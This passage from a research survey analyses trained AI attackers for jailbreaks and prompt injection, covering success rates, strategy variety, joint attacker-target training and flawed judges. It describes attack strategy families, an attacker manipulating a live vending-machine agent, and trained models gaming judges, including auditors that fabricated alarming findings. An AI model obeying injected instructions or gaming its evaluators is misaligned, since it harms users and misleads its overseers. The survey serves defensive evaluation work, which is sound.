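|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | One-shot prompting | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Jailbreaks | Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
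| Jailbreaks | Curiosity-based training | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Jailbreaks | Separate goals, single attempts | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Jailbreaks | Separate goals, series of attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Jailbreaks | The same, rewarding variety of style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Prompt injection | One-shot prompting | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Prompt injection | Separate goals, single attempts | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
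| Prompt injection | Separate goals, series of attempts | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Prompt injection | The same, rewarding variety of style | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

On jailbreaks, the new methods recovered about half the variety that ordinary reinforcement learning lost, but their success rates were 7 to 17 points lower. The curiosity result is hard to interpret because success varied by 42 points (presumably one standard deviation) across three runs. Beutel and colleagues also read the attacks and found that those from the curiosity-trained attacker looked much more alike than the scores suggested.

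The jailbreak figures have a more serious weakness. They count any reply that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged, whether or not it met the assigned goal. By the goals' own criteria, the attackers that made a series of attempts succeeded only 3% of the time, and the single-attempt version 15%. Training rewarded the average of the filter's score and the goal's score, and the attackers mostly elicited the same kind of flagged reply whatever the goal. The prompt injection results are better evidence for the method, because there the goal's score was the only measure of success.

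### Jailbreak-R1 and its three stages

In *Jailbreak-R1*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) tried to make their attacker's prompts varied before training it to succeed. In the Red-TTT study, this attacker's lead over an untrained one grew with the number of attempts.

In the first stage, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 2,000 examples modelled on known jailbreaks, which they had selected to be as different as possible. The second stage used reinforcement learning without a target, rewarding the attacker for prompts that kept to the objective and differed from the others in their group. The attacker had to succeed only in the third stage, first against badly weakened copies of the target and then against stronger ones. In that stage, it earned extra reward for being different only when an attempt succeeded, and failed attempts earned nothing.

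Averaged over eight targets, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on about 65% of HarmBench objectives, with a variety score of 0.98. Among the prompted methods, AutoDAN-Turbo reached 52% and 0.92, and PAIR 42% and 0.75. Without its first stage, Jailbreak-R1 reached 56% and 0.86, making it more successful than AutoDAN-Turbo but less varied. Much of Jailbreak-R1's variety therefore seems to come from the collection of existing jailbreaks it started with. Guo and colleagues also report that, overall, training made the attackers more successful but less varied, even with a reward for being different.

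### New wording, old strategy

In the lemon game, "Which yellow fruit goes in a drizzle cake?" and "I'm baking a loaf, whose zest should I grate?" share almost no words, but they use the same strategy, and a developer would fix them together. A request to translate "citron" from French is a different strategy. A reward for variety can easily produce new wordings of one strategy without producing any new strategies.

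In AdvGRPO, Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed that their attacker was settling on a few framings and that its word choice was becoming more predictable. They tried two remedies that act on individual tokens. The first rewarded the attacker for less predictable opening words whenever predictability rose too far. The second, OPEFO, rebalanced each training update to keep predictability about the same. They then compared three attackers trained identically apart from the remedy.

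With no remedy, the attacker succeeded in 83.9% of attempts, with a Self-BLEU of 0.42 (lower means less repeated wording). The first remedy reduced Self-BLEU to 0.30 and made the prompts slightly more varied in meaning, but the success rate fell to 73.4%. Applying it more strongly made the prompts incoherent. With OPEFO, the success rate was 83.8% and variety barely changed, because there was very little to rebalance.

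In the samples the researchers read, the attacker with no remedy and the one with OPEFO nearly always presented the request as fiction of one particular genre. The first remedy added some professional settings, but the attacker still put the request inside a harmless-looking scenario. A token-level remedy can change the attacker's first word, but the new word may just begin another version of the same story. Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward has to distinguish between strategies, and suggest rewarding those that the rest of the group isn't using.

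*PIPETTE* (2026) reports the same pattern in prompt injection. The trained attackers it examines could earn their variety rewards by rewording a few strategies, and their coverage of a set of unseen attacks stopped growing during training. To fix this, it keeps a running dictionary of strategies and rewards attacks the dictionary doesn't cover. The dictionary has to be updated, because otherwise the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it.

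*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the group-based idea. A judge labels the strategies in each conversation, and the attacker receives extra reward for using strategies that are underused in its group and for differences in content. Only attempts above a minimum level of success receive either bonus. In a small test with 150 attempts, removing that minimum raised the variety score from 0.26 to 0.32 but cut the success rate from 67% to 41%.

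### What each measure misses

| Measure | What it compares | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Self-BLEU | Shared sequences of words | A reworded trick counts as new |
| Embedding distance | Overall meaning, as a language model represents it | Most of the distance comes from the objective, and some from length |
| Embedding distance with the objective removed | Whatever meaning is left | A new character or tone can look like a new strategy |
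| Strategy labels | How many named strategies appear, and how evenly | Strategies missing from the list, and repetition within a strategy |

An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. Song and colleagues measured how the similarity between two prompts' embeddings depends on the prompts' objectives and strategies. Using one embedding model and one list of strategies, they found an average similarity of 0.72 when both the objective and the strategy were the same, 0.65 when only the strategy differed, and 0.35 when only the objective differed. By this measure, an attacker that used the baking question for "lemon", "cinnamon" and "nutmeg" would look more varied than one that used three strategies for "lemon" alone.

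Prompt length also affects measured variety. Tava found that longer prompts tend to have more similar embeddings, and the attackers' prompts grew longer in training. Comparing prompts of similar length reduced the measured loss of variety from 37–39% to 28–32%.

Even a careful embedding measure can give a different result from strategy labels. Two of Tava's runs ended with almost the same embedding spread, 64% and 62% of the original. In one, 79% of the last batch's successes came from a single family of strategies. In the other, the largest family accounted for only 32% and three more for at least 17% each, so a developer would have learned much more from that run.

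The choice of measure can also reverse a ranking. Guo's group scored Jailbreak-R1 as more varied than AutoDAN-Turbo against every target. When Song and colleagues ran both on HarmBench and removed the objective from the embeddings, AutoDAN-Turbo scored higher, 0.34 to 0.32. They may have set up AutoDAN-Turbo differently, so the measure might not be the only reason for the reversal.

### Does prompting keep an advantage?

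One-shot prompting produced the most varied attacks in Beutel's tests, but 98% or 99% of them failed. Developers learn very little from failed attacks, however varied, so the useful measure is how many different attacks work. Training can increase that number even while it makes the attacker more repetitive.

Tava's records allow a rough check. The table compares the first three batches of training attempts with the last three, summed over the three runs. Each column covers 13,824 attempts, and the counts are calculated from the published percentages.

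| Family of strategies | Successes in the first batches | Successes in the last batches |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical framing | 78 | about 3,550 |
| Changing the format | 288 | about 880 |
| Overriding instructions | 91 | about 430 |
| Invented context | 56 | about 620 |
| Role-play | 21 | about 120 |
| Disguised wording | 3 | about 6 |
| Claims of authority | 4 | 2 at most |
| Total | 541 | 5,616 |

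Hypothetical framing grew from 14% of successes to 63%, so the attacker's successes clearly became less varied. But in five of the seven families, the attacker also had at least three times as many successes as before, even though the target had meanwhile been trained to resist it. Only claims of authority seem to have declined, and they account for very few successes. With the same number of attempts, a tester would have found more successful prompts using the trained attacker in almost every family. However, the seven families are broad, and the extra successes within a family could be copies of one template.

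A prompted attacker can still beat a trained one on both success and variety against a harder target. Song and colleagues gave each method ten attempts at HarmBench objectives against Claude Opus 4.6. SEMA, trained only for success, achieved 24.5% of the objectives with a variety score of 0.20. Crescendo, a prompted method, achieved 40.9% with a score of 0.32. The researchers' own attacker, trained for both success and variety, achieved 52.8% with a score of 0.36. The variety scores include failed attacks, so the researchers also counted distinct strategies among equal numbers of successes. Their attacker used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many as SEMA, depending on the target, and more than any other method in that comparison. Crescendo's advantage over SEMA therefore seems to come from the lack of a variety reward in SEMA's training, although the methods also used different attacker models.

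Another way to keep variety is to take the choice of strategy away from the trained model. *Red-Bandit* (Ziakas, Loo and colleagues, 2025) trained ten separate attackers, one for each style of attack. When the style was chosen at random, training raised first-attempt success against Llama 3.1 8B from 38.5% to 55.8%, and all ten styles stayed in nearly equal use. When a bandit algorithm chose styles according to what had worked, success rose to 50.9% without training and 58.7% with it, but the choice of styles became about a third less even in both cases. Because this happened even without training, a prompted system that learns what works can start repeating itself too. The test counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and it didn't measure repetition within a style.

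## What happens when the target is trained against a learned attacker?

An attack success rate depends on both the attacker and the target. If the lemon chatbot's developer trains it to resist baking questions, an attacker that relies on them will succeed less often, even though the attacker hasn't changed. Training the attacker against the new chatbot may then raise the rate again.

Developers build trained attackers largely to supply this kind of training data. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an early case in which the company used reinforcement learning to find and fix weaknesses in its browser agent before outsiders could exploit them. OpenAI announced a larger effort of the same kind, GPT-Red, in July 2026.

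### How OpenAI trained GPT-Red

GPT-Red mostly writes prompt injections. An *indirect* injection is hidden in material that the target reads. A *direct* injection is sent as an ordinary message and is meant to override higher-ranking instructions, such as the company's rule against "lemon".

Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model, and trained it by *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets learn at the same time. Each round begins with an ordinary task, such as summarising a customer's emails. The attacker may change only what an outsider could plausibly control, such as the text of one email. It tries drafts on the target, reads the results and submits a final version. If the attack keeps to the rules, the target attempts the task with the attack in place. The attacker earns a reward if the target follows the attack's instructions. The target earns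 one for resisting and finishing its original task, so it gains nothing by refusing to work. The run took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model.

Smaller experiments led to this design. With a single target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks, whereas varied targets encouraged it to look for each one's particular weaknesses. Attackers trained against a fixed target became good at beating it but did worse against others.

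Another of these experiments compares reinforcement learning with prompting by measuring how much the target learns from each attacker. The researchers trained targets against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could test its drafts, and an attacker that learned through self-play. The targets that faced the self-play attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. A likely reason is that a prompted attacker stays the same while the target improves, so it soon produces few attacks that the target can still learn from.

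### GPT-Red against people and a prompted model

OpenAI tested GPT-Red against GPT-5.1 in scenarios recreated from a public competition in which people had written indirect prompt injections. Neither the scenarios nor the goals had appeared in GPT-Red's training. Wallace and colleagues reported that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the human testers.

Training accounts for only part of this gap. A prompted GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without access to the target, and much better when it could test its drafts. GPT-Red did better still when the two were compared at the same number of test queries, though it also tended to use more queries.

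The human figure is also ambiguous. The announcement describes it as the share of scenarios, while the paper describes it as an average success rate, which could mean the share of attempts. The two measures can differ greatly. In a separate competition that Nasr and colleagues ran with more than 500 participants, people as a group succeeded in every scenario. Wallace and colleagues themselves caution that GPT-Red isn't generally better than people, who may think of kinds of attack that it never generates.

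A comparison on ten data-theft tasks better isolates the effect of training. GPT-Red and a prompted GPT-5.5 each tried to make OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, leak sensitive data. Both attackers used the same search system, which let them choose the next task to attack and apply lessons from one task to another. Over three separate runs each, they progressed at a similar rate on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. GPT-Red also needed fewer tokens for its successes.

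GPT-Red began as GPT-5.5, so this comparison is close to a before-and-after test of one model. The baseline is also far stronger than the 7- to 14-billion-parameter attackers in most studies, and is probably the strongest prompted attacker yet compared with a trained one. The result is therefore good evidence that training can improve even an attacker built from a frontier model and a capable search system.

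With only ten tasks, however, each one is worth ten percentage points. The three runs repeated the same tasks, so they show how much luck affects the search but not how the attackers would do on other tasks. The comparison counts the tokens the attackers used but leaves out the very large amount of compute used to train GPT-Red. Refusals may also have affected the result, because GPT-5.5's safety training could make it reluctant to attack. In some other experiments, the researchers used an internal attacker trained only to be helpful, which would have been a useful third attacker to compare here.

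GPT-Red also attacked a live AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulation, it achieved all three of its goals, which were to get the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. The test shows that attacks developed in simulation can work on a live system. OpenAI reports no attempt by a prompted attacker, so the test doesn't show whether a trained attacker was necessary.

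### How much more robust was the next model?

Once GPT-Red was trained, OpenAI used it to generate attacks and included them in the training of GPT-5.6. The resulting model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. An early version of GPT-Red had found a class of attacks that imitate the target's reasoning. These attacks succeeded up to 95% of the time or more against GPT-5.1, but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

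A model can become harder to attack simply by refusing requests unnecessarily or losing general ability. Wallace and colleagues tested for both and report that ordinary capabilities were unaffected. The announcement gives no figures for these tests, so a small loss can't be ruled out.

The 0.05% is the most favourable of several results.

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's direct injections | Failed on 0.05% |
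| Attacks that people wrote for the competition | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Failed in under 4% of attempts |
| Indirect injections of kinds kept out of training | Resisted from just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |

For the last row, Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and tested it on the stronger half. They also held out some complete datasets and all the coding tasks. Grading errors might keep even a perfect model from scoring 100%, but GPT-5.6 clearly remained more vulnerable to these attacks than to the direct injections. The fall from 84% against GPT-5.1 to under 4% against GPT-5.6 in the competition's scenarios is not an exact comparison either, because the first figure is a percentage of scenarios and the second is a percentage of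 attempts.

Comparing successive GPT models doesn't isolate GPT-Red's contribution either, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI had already used earlier versions of the attacker to train several of them. The small experiment with three kinds of attacker is better evidence that learned attackers improve the target, although it was much less realistic.

OpenAI has continued with this approach. In *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, 鲍 reports results from OpenAI's system card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026). In tests that used GPT-Red's methods, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. GPT-6 Luna, the model for free users, resisted 99.79% and 95.80%.

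### Joint training in academic studies

Academic researchers have trained attackers and targets together on a much smaller scale, mostly with jailbreaks. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model plays both roles. As the attacker, it rewrites harmful requests to look harmless, or harmless ones to look harmful. As the target, it answers the rewritten requests. In both roles, the model reasons privately before writing. The attacker wins if the target gives a harmful answer or refuses a harmless request, so refusing everything is a losing strategy for the target.

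Liu, Jiang and colleagues support the method with a theorem about a simplified version of the game. A judge gives each exchange a score r between −1 and 1, where a negative score means that the reply was unsafe and a plain refusal scores 0. The target tries to raise the expected score, and the attacker tries to lower it:

min over attackers, max over targets, of E[r(prompt, reply)]

The theorem concerns a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour. At equilibrium, the expected score can't be below 0, because the target could then do better by refusing everything. No prompt can draw a reply that scores below 0 either, because the attacker would switch to that prompt. The target therefore gives a safe reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never uses.

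This guarantee covers only what the judge classifies as unsafe, and it assumes that the attacker could find and use any prompt that works, though real attackers miss many. The researchers acknowledge that training is unlikely to reach an exact equilibrium, and the full system adds rewards and training data that the simplified game lacks. The theorem gives a reason to train both sides together, but it doesn't prove that the resulting model is safe.

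Liu, Jiang and colleagues trained copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model either by self-play or against a fixed set of attacks. Both versions also received the same extra training on ordinary conversation. On WildJailbreak, a collection of disguised harmful requests, attacks succeeded 74.2% of the time against the original model, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. On DAN, a set of jailbreaks named after the "Do Anything Now" prompts that circulated online, the two methods were nearly equal, at 10.4% and 10.6%. Self-play without the conversational training lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak further, to 27.2%, but the model's win rate against GPT-4o in a test of general helpfulness fell from 36.9% to 21.0%.

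A changing target also helps keep the attacks varied. One tactic accounted for 86.3% of the attacks when the target's weights stayed fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 30% with self-play.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) train separate attacker and target models instead of using one model for both, because a model that can write harmful attacks on request is itself unsafe as a target. Their system, AdvGame, also doesn't treat one side's loss as the other's gain. If an attacker confuses the lemon chatbot into replying with gibberish, the chatbot has failed, but the attacker still hasn't obtained "lemon". The attacker therefore gets no reward for gibberish and has to make the target treat a harmful request as harmless, or a harmless one as harmful. The judge compares pairs of replies instead of scoring each one, because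 language models tend to be better at picking the safer of two replies than at scoring consistently.

AdvGRPO, whose attackers reached success rates of up to 91% against GPT-4.1, can also train a target. It updates two models in turn and mixes harmless requests into the target's training. Bullwinkel and colleagues compared the resulting targets with those from the other two systems, using figures published by Paulus and colleagues. Every row in the table below starts from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The first four columns of figures give attack success rates, so lower is better. The next two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, and the last two measure knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

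| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildGuardTest | Harmless requests answered, XSTest | Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | Knowledge (MMLU) | Instructions (IFBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 23.7% | 95.6% | 99.2% | 73.5 | 31.3 |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 22.0% | 82.8% | 98.4% | 71.9 | 25.9 |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 1.2% | 81.2% | 94.4% | 71.8 | 30.7 |
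| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 2.0% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 73.4 | 29.7 |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 1.7% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 73.3 | 31.3 |

AdvGame produced the safest target, but that target refused almost a fifth of the harmless requests in XSTest. AdvGRPO's target avoided most of those refusals and kept slightly more of its general ability. Training with AdvGRPO's larger attacker produced a safer target than training with its smaller one, which Bullwinkel and colleagues take as a sign that stronger attackers produce more robust targets. But the safer target also answered fewer of the harmless WildJailbreak requests (88.8% compared with 95.6%), so it may be safer partly because it is more cautious.

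The table may be unfair to Self-RedTeam. In their own tests on the same Qwen model, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that it answered 96.0% of the harmless XSTest requests, compared with 82.8% in the table, and that 22.2% of DAN attacks succeeded, compared with 36.6%. The two groups may have tested different versions, since the extra conversational training is optional. However, Liu, Jiang and colleagues found that 48.9% of WildJailbreak attacks succeeded, which is worse than the table's figure.

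In AdvGRPO, the target also ended up less robust on average when the attacker started out too weak. The researchers normally train the attacker by itself before joint training begins. When they skipped this step, the average attack success rate on WildJailbreak after joint training was 32.1% instead of 21.8%, although results varied widely between runs. They explain that deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so the target quickly gets ahead. Nearly all its replies then earn the same high reward, which leaves it little to learn from.

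### Does robustness to one attacker extend to others?

Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their target struggled with unfamiliar jailbreaks and suggest that the attacker it trained against used too few kinds of attack. The evidence is clearest on DAN, where training with the 14B attacker cut the success rate by only 39%, compared with 93% on WildGuardTest. On WildJailbreak, it cut the rate by 75%, the same as on HarmBench, so the remaining 21.2% success rate mostly reflects how vulnerable the original model was. AdvGame cut the DAN rate by 74%, which suggests that joint training doesn't have to leave this weakness, though AdvGame's greater tendency to refuse would help against any jailbreak.

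Old jailbreaks can't adapt to the target, so in that respect they are an easy test. Liu, Jiang and colleagues also ran attacks that do adapt. PAIR's success rate against the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. The rate for X-Teaming, which plans attacks over several messages, fell from 76% to 66% against the same model and from 88% to 80% against the 7-billion-parameter model. The X-Teaming results are all even whole percentages, which would fit a test of 50 objectives, and in a test that small, falls of eight or ten points could be due to chance. Self-RedTeam trains on single exchanges, so attacks spread over a conversation may have been new to its targets.

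Nasr and colleagues argue that a defense should be tested against attackers who know how it works and have plenty of computing power. They attacked 12 published defenses with methods that included reinforcement learning, automated search and human testers, choosing whichever seemed most likely to work against each defense. Success rates exceeded 90% against most of the 12, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for the majority. Some of the defenses involved training the model on attacks, but those attacks came from existing methods rather than from an attacker that learned alongside the target, so the study doesn't show that joint training fails. It shows that a near-zero success rate may be weak evidence of a defense's strength when the attacker hasn't adapted to it.

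The same caution applies to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.05% figure, because OpenAI trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks after GPT-Red had finished learning. GPT-Red could still adjust its drafts in the competition's scenarios, but its weights had not changed in response to GPT-5.6.

Yin, Jin and colleagues trained their attacker against two other models in the GPT-5.6 family, Luna and Terra, which were not retrained in response. The attacker trained against Terra also succeeded in about a fifth of its attempts against GPT-6 Luna, the model that resisted 95.80% of indirect injections in OpenAI's own tests. The two groups used different scenarios and perhaps different versions of GPT-6 Luna, so the figures don't contradict each other, but they show how much a robustness score depends on the attacker. Before training, the same attacker never succeeded against GPT-6 Luna, so a developer who tested the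 model only with the untrained attacker would have missed this weakness.

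## How far can the reported success rates be trusted?

A success rate depends on the judge as well as on the attacker and the target. Suppose the lemon chatbot's developer uses a language model as the judge, and the judge sometimes mistakes "melon" for "lemon". A prompted attacker that never sees its scores will benefit from this mistake only by accident. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever the judge accepts, so it can train an attacker to elicit the word "melon".

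Say that two attackers each get "lemon" in 20% of their attempts, and that the judge accepts half of all "melon" replies.

| | Prompted attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Replies of "lemon" | 20% | 20% |
| Replies of "melon" | 4% | 60% |
| "Melon" replies that the judge accepts | 2% | 30% |
| Measured success rate | 22% | 50% |

The measured success rate is s + m × f, where s is the true success rate, m is the share of attempts that draw the misleading reply, and f is the judge's false positive rate on such replies. The trained attacker seems to lead by 28 points, although it is no better at getting "lemon". A check of the judge before training could easily miss these false positives, because the judge is wrong about only 2% of the prompted attacker's attempts.

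An attacker can also benefit from a judge's mistakes without learning anything. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of replies at random, an attacker with 120 attempts will get at least one false success on 70% of the objectives it can't achieve (1 − 0.99^120). *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues, 2026) calls this implicit judge hacking. In explicit judge hacking, the attack uses the judge's scores to improve. Giving both attackers in a comparison the same number of attempts helps to even out implicit hacking but not explicit hacking.

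A judge's flaws can be exploited without changing any model's weights. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic system that improved another model only by rewriting its prompt. The judge gave higher scores for certain keywords, and the system began wrapping every explanation in boilerplate full of them. PAIR and TAP also show the attacker a judge's scores, so they could in principle do the same, though they have far fewer attempts than a training run to discover a flaw in the judge.

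### Which mistakes does training exploit?

The best evidence on this comes from mathematics. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small model with GRPO, using a language-model judge as the only source of reward. These judges sometimes accept non-answers, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". To predict which non-answer the model would exploit first, the researchers multiplied how often it already produced each one by how often the judge accepted it. In the melon example, this product is 4% × 50%, or 2%.

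Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, and the non-answer with the highest product came first in all 12. Going by the judge's false positive rate alone identified the right one in only six. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where correct answers were scarce, so an accepted non-answer received about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy ones. If attackers behave similarly, judge errors will distort results most against well-defended targets, where real successes are rarest.

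But not every trained attacker may learn to cheat. In the study, the model hardly ever produced these non-answers on its own, and training didn't lead to exploitation within 300 steps. To get exploitation, the researchers had to add non-answers to the model's earlier training. A jailbreak attacker may learn to cheat without this step, because vague or half-compliant replies are common, but nobody has run the same test on jailbreaks.

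Anthropic researchers ran into the problem in related work outside jailbreaking. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. They first tried two simple rewards: a score for how concerning the results were, and a yes-or-no reward on targets with a planted behaviour. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or announce conclusions they hadn't established.

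Two changes helped. The researchers had a judge compare pairs of investigations of the same target instead of scoring each one separately, and they mixed in targets with nothing planted in them. They found the second change necessary to keep false alarms rare. The best auditor, built on the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, then matched the larger Opus 4.6 on their combined measure. Red teamers could similarly give the judge regular replies they know to be harmless.

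The form of the reward can matter too. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained target models to be safer and studied the opposite mistake, where a judge passes harmful replies as safe. When the reward was the judge's estimated probability of harm, the amount of confidently missed harm fell in all 11 runs, according to their main reference model. It rose in both runs where they reduced the same judge's output to a yes or no.

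### Red-TTT under a second judge

*Red-TTT*, the attacker that learns during the attack, may have exploited the HarmBench classifier, which supplied part of its reward and also judged whether it had succeeded. In an ablation that removed the classifier from the reward, learning brought no improvement. We would expect that result whether the classifier had given useful guidance or the attacker had exploited it, so the ablation can't settle the question.

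The researchers therefore rescored the final replies with Gemini 3 Flash, which was not used in training. They used it once with the HarmBench classifier's instructions and once with a stricter rubric, which required a reply to be unsafe, relevant and useful. In each cell below, the first figure is for the frozen attacker's best of 120 attempts and the second is for Red-TTT with the same number of attempts.

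| Target | HarmBench classifier | Gemini, same instructions | Gemini, stricter rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% / 66.0% | 37.5% / 45.5% | 25.5% / 31.0% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 27.5% / 47.5% | 3.5% / 7.5% | 2.5% / 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% / 71.5% | 36.5% / 49.5% | 26.5% / 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% / 44.0% | 23.5% / 35.5% | 17.5% / 27.5% |
| Average | 38.1% / 57.3% | 25.3% / 34.5% | 18.0% / 25.5% |

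Red-TTT stayed ahead in every comparison, but its average lead fell from 19 points to 9 with the same instructions and to 7.5 with the stricter rubric. The ratio between the two attackers' success rates fell only from 1.5 to about 1.4, so the paper's description of the effect as undiminished is nearly true of the ratio but not of the lead in points. With 200 objectives, the remaining leads against Llama 3 8B and GPT-oss-20B could each be due to chance, though it is very unlikely that all four leads are.

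Most of the inflation appears to come from picking one reply out of 120, which is the implicit kind of judge hacking, rather than from learning to exploit the classifier. When Gemini judged the replies using the same instructions, the frozen attacker's average fell to 66% of its original value and Red-TTT's to 60%, so the frozen attacker had benefited from the classifier's mistakes almost as much as Red-TTT. With only one attempt, the success rate hardly changed, going from 5.5% to 5.1%.

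The rescored figures may be somewhat too low, because Gemini scored only one of the 120 replies for each objective. That reply was chosen without Gemini, which might have rated a different one as a success. Even so, the two judges differ widely on GPT-oss-20B. The classifier rated Red-TTT successful on 95 of the 200 objectives, while Gemini rated it successful on 15, so the evidence that learning often breaks this target rests largely on a single classifier.

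The researchers rescored only the attacks that started from the zero-shot attacker, not the other eight configurations, which include those built on Jailbreak-R1. Jailbreak-R1's lead over the zero-shot attacker, one of the better arguments for training in advance, has therefore not been checked by a second scoring.

A second judge may also repeat some of the first one's mistakes. Lee and colleagues found that Jev, the judging model that also guided the JSB attack, rated 30 of 267 harmful replies safe with high confidence. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, when about three would be expected if the two models' errors were independent. These errors were missed harms rather than false successes, but Schwinn and colleagues also found objectives on which judges agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. Agreement between judges is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with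 people.

### What different judges count as success

| Kind of judge | What counts as success | What it can get wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | The reply contains no phrase from a list of refusals | It accepts nonsense and harmless answers |
| Similarity to a reference | The reply is close in meaning to a sample answer | It accepts safe advice on the same topic |
| Classifier | A trained model labels the reply as the forbidden behaviour | It may misjudge unfamiliar kinds of text |
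| Graded rubric | A language model's scores, for example for specificity, pass a threshold | It may reward confident invention |
| Check of actions | The target carried out the forbidden action | It ignores near misses and other harm |

Refusal matching can make a reported success rate too low or too high. In Red-TTT, a reply must pass both a classifier and a refusal-phrase check to count as a success, so the check can only lower the rate. Its list of phrases includes "is not", so it would treat "A lime is not a lemon" as a refusal even though the chatbot said the forbidden word. When refusal matching is the only test, as it was for Red-Bandit, it can also raise the rate.

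Checks of a model's actions, like the one Nellessen and Kachman used for Slingshot, are the hardest to fool. But a language model counted the refusals in their study, so the refusal rates are less certain than the success rates. The selection of tasks is a bigger concern for Slingshot's headline figure than the judging.

A reply that doesn't refuse can still be useless. In the Red-TTT study, when Gemini judged replies by the stricter rubric instead of the HarmBench instructions, the frozen attacker lost about 29% of its successes and Red-TTT lost 26%. A language model still decided which replies were useful, and nobody tested whether the answers would work. Human labels don't necessarily measure usefulness either, since Schwinn and colleagues' annotators counted a reply as harmful if it showed an intention to comply, even if its content was wrong.

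Studies that compare automated judges with human raters reach very different conclusions. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, found that a judge made of several cooperating language models gave an overall success rate within 0.34 points of the human one. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points and a single yes-or-no prompt by 11.66. The most accurate judge also used about 18 times as many tokens as Llama Guard.

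Schwinn and colleagues collected human labels for more than 6,000 replies from four open models and concluded that automatic judges did only slightly better than chance. On direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the HarmBench classifier's verdicts matched the human labels as little as 45% of the time.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. Schwinn's group labelled only replies that another judge had already accepted, which left out the obvious refusals that almost any judge gets right. Xu's group compared overall rates, in which false positives and false negatives can cancel out. Schwinn's more pessimistic result is more relevant to interpreting a success rate, because every success counted is a reply that a judge accepted.

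Schwinn and colleagues also corrected success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of accepted replies that people considered harmful. In one comparison, a best-of-N attack had the highest success rate before this correction and the lowest after it. The correction is rough because an objective with several accepted replies is more likely to include a real success than an objective with only one. They therefore recommend collecting several accepted replies per objective instead of stopping at the first.

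Their data also allow a small test of explicit hacking. GCG searches for character strings, and its variant GCG-REINFORCE also uses a judge's scores. One automatic judge scored 0.64 at telling harmful replies from harmless ones for GCG but 0.48 for the variant, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. We would expect this drop if optimising against a judge produces replies that judges misclassify, though neither method trains an attacker model.

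### A control and repeated runs

A comparison needs a control to show what happens without the attack. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) point out that the method they study had never been tested with one. They added a control by sending unmodified harmful requests through the same system. They also trained the attacker with five random seeds and reported 95% confidence intervals.

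Their reinforcement learning trains a small network to choose one of five ways to rewrite a jailbreak template, such as shortening or rephrasing it. A language model then carries out the rewrite and, as in TRAP, isn't itself trained. The network's reward is either a graded score for how closely the target's reply resembles a reference answer, or a yes-or-no verdict on whether the resemblance passes a threshold.

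| Target | Unmodified requests | Yes-or-no reward | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|
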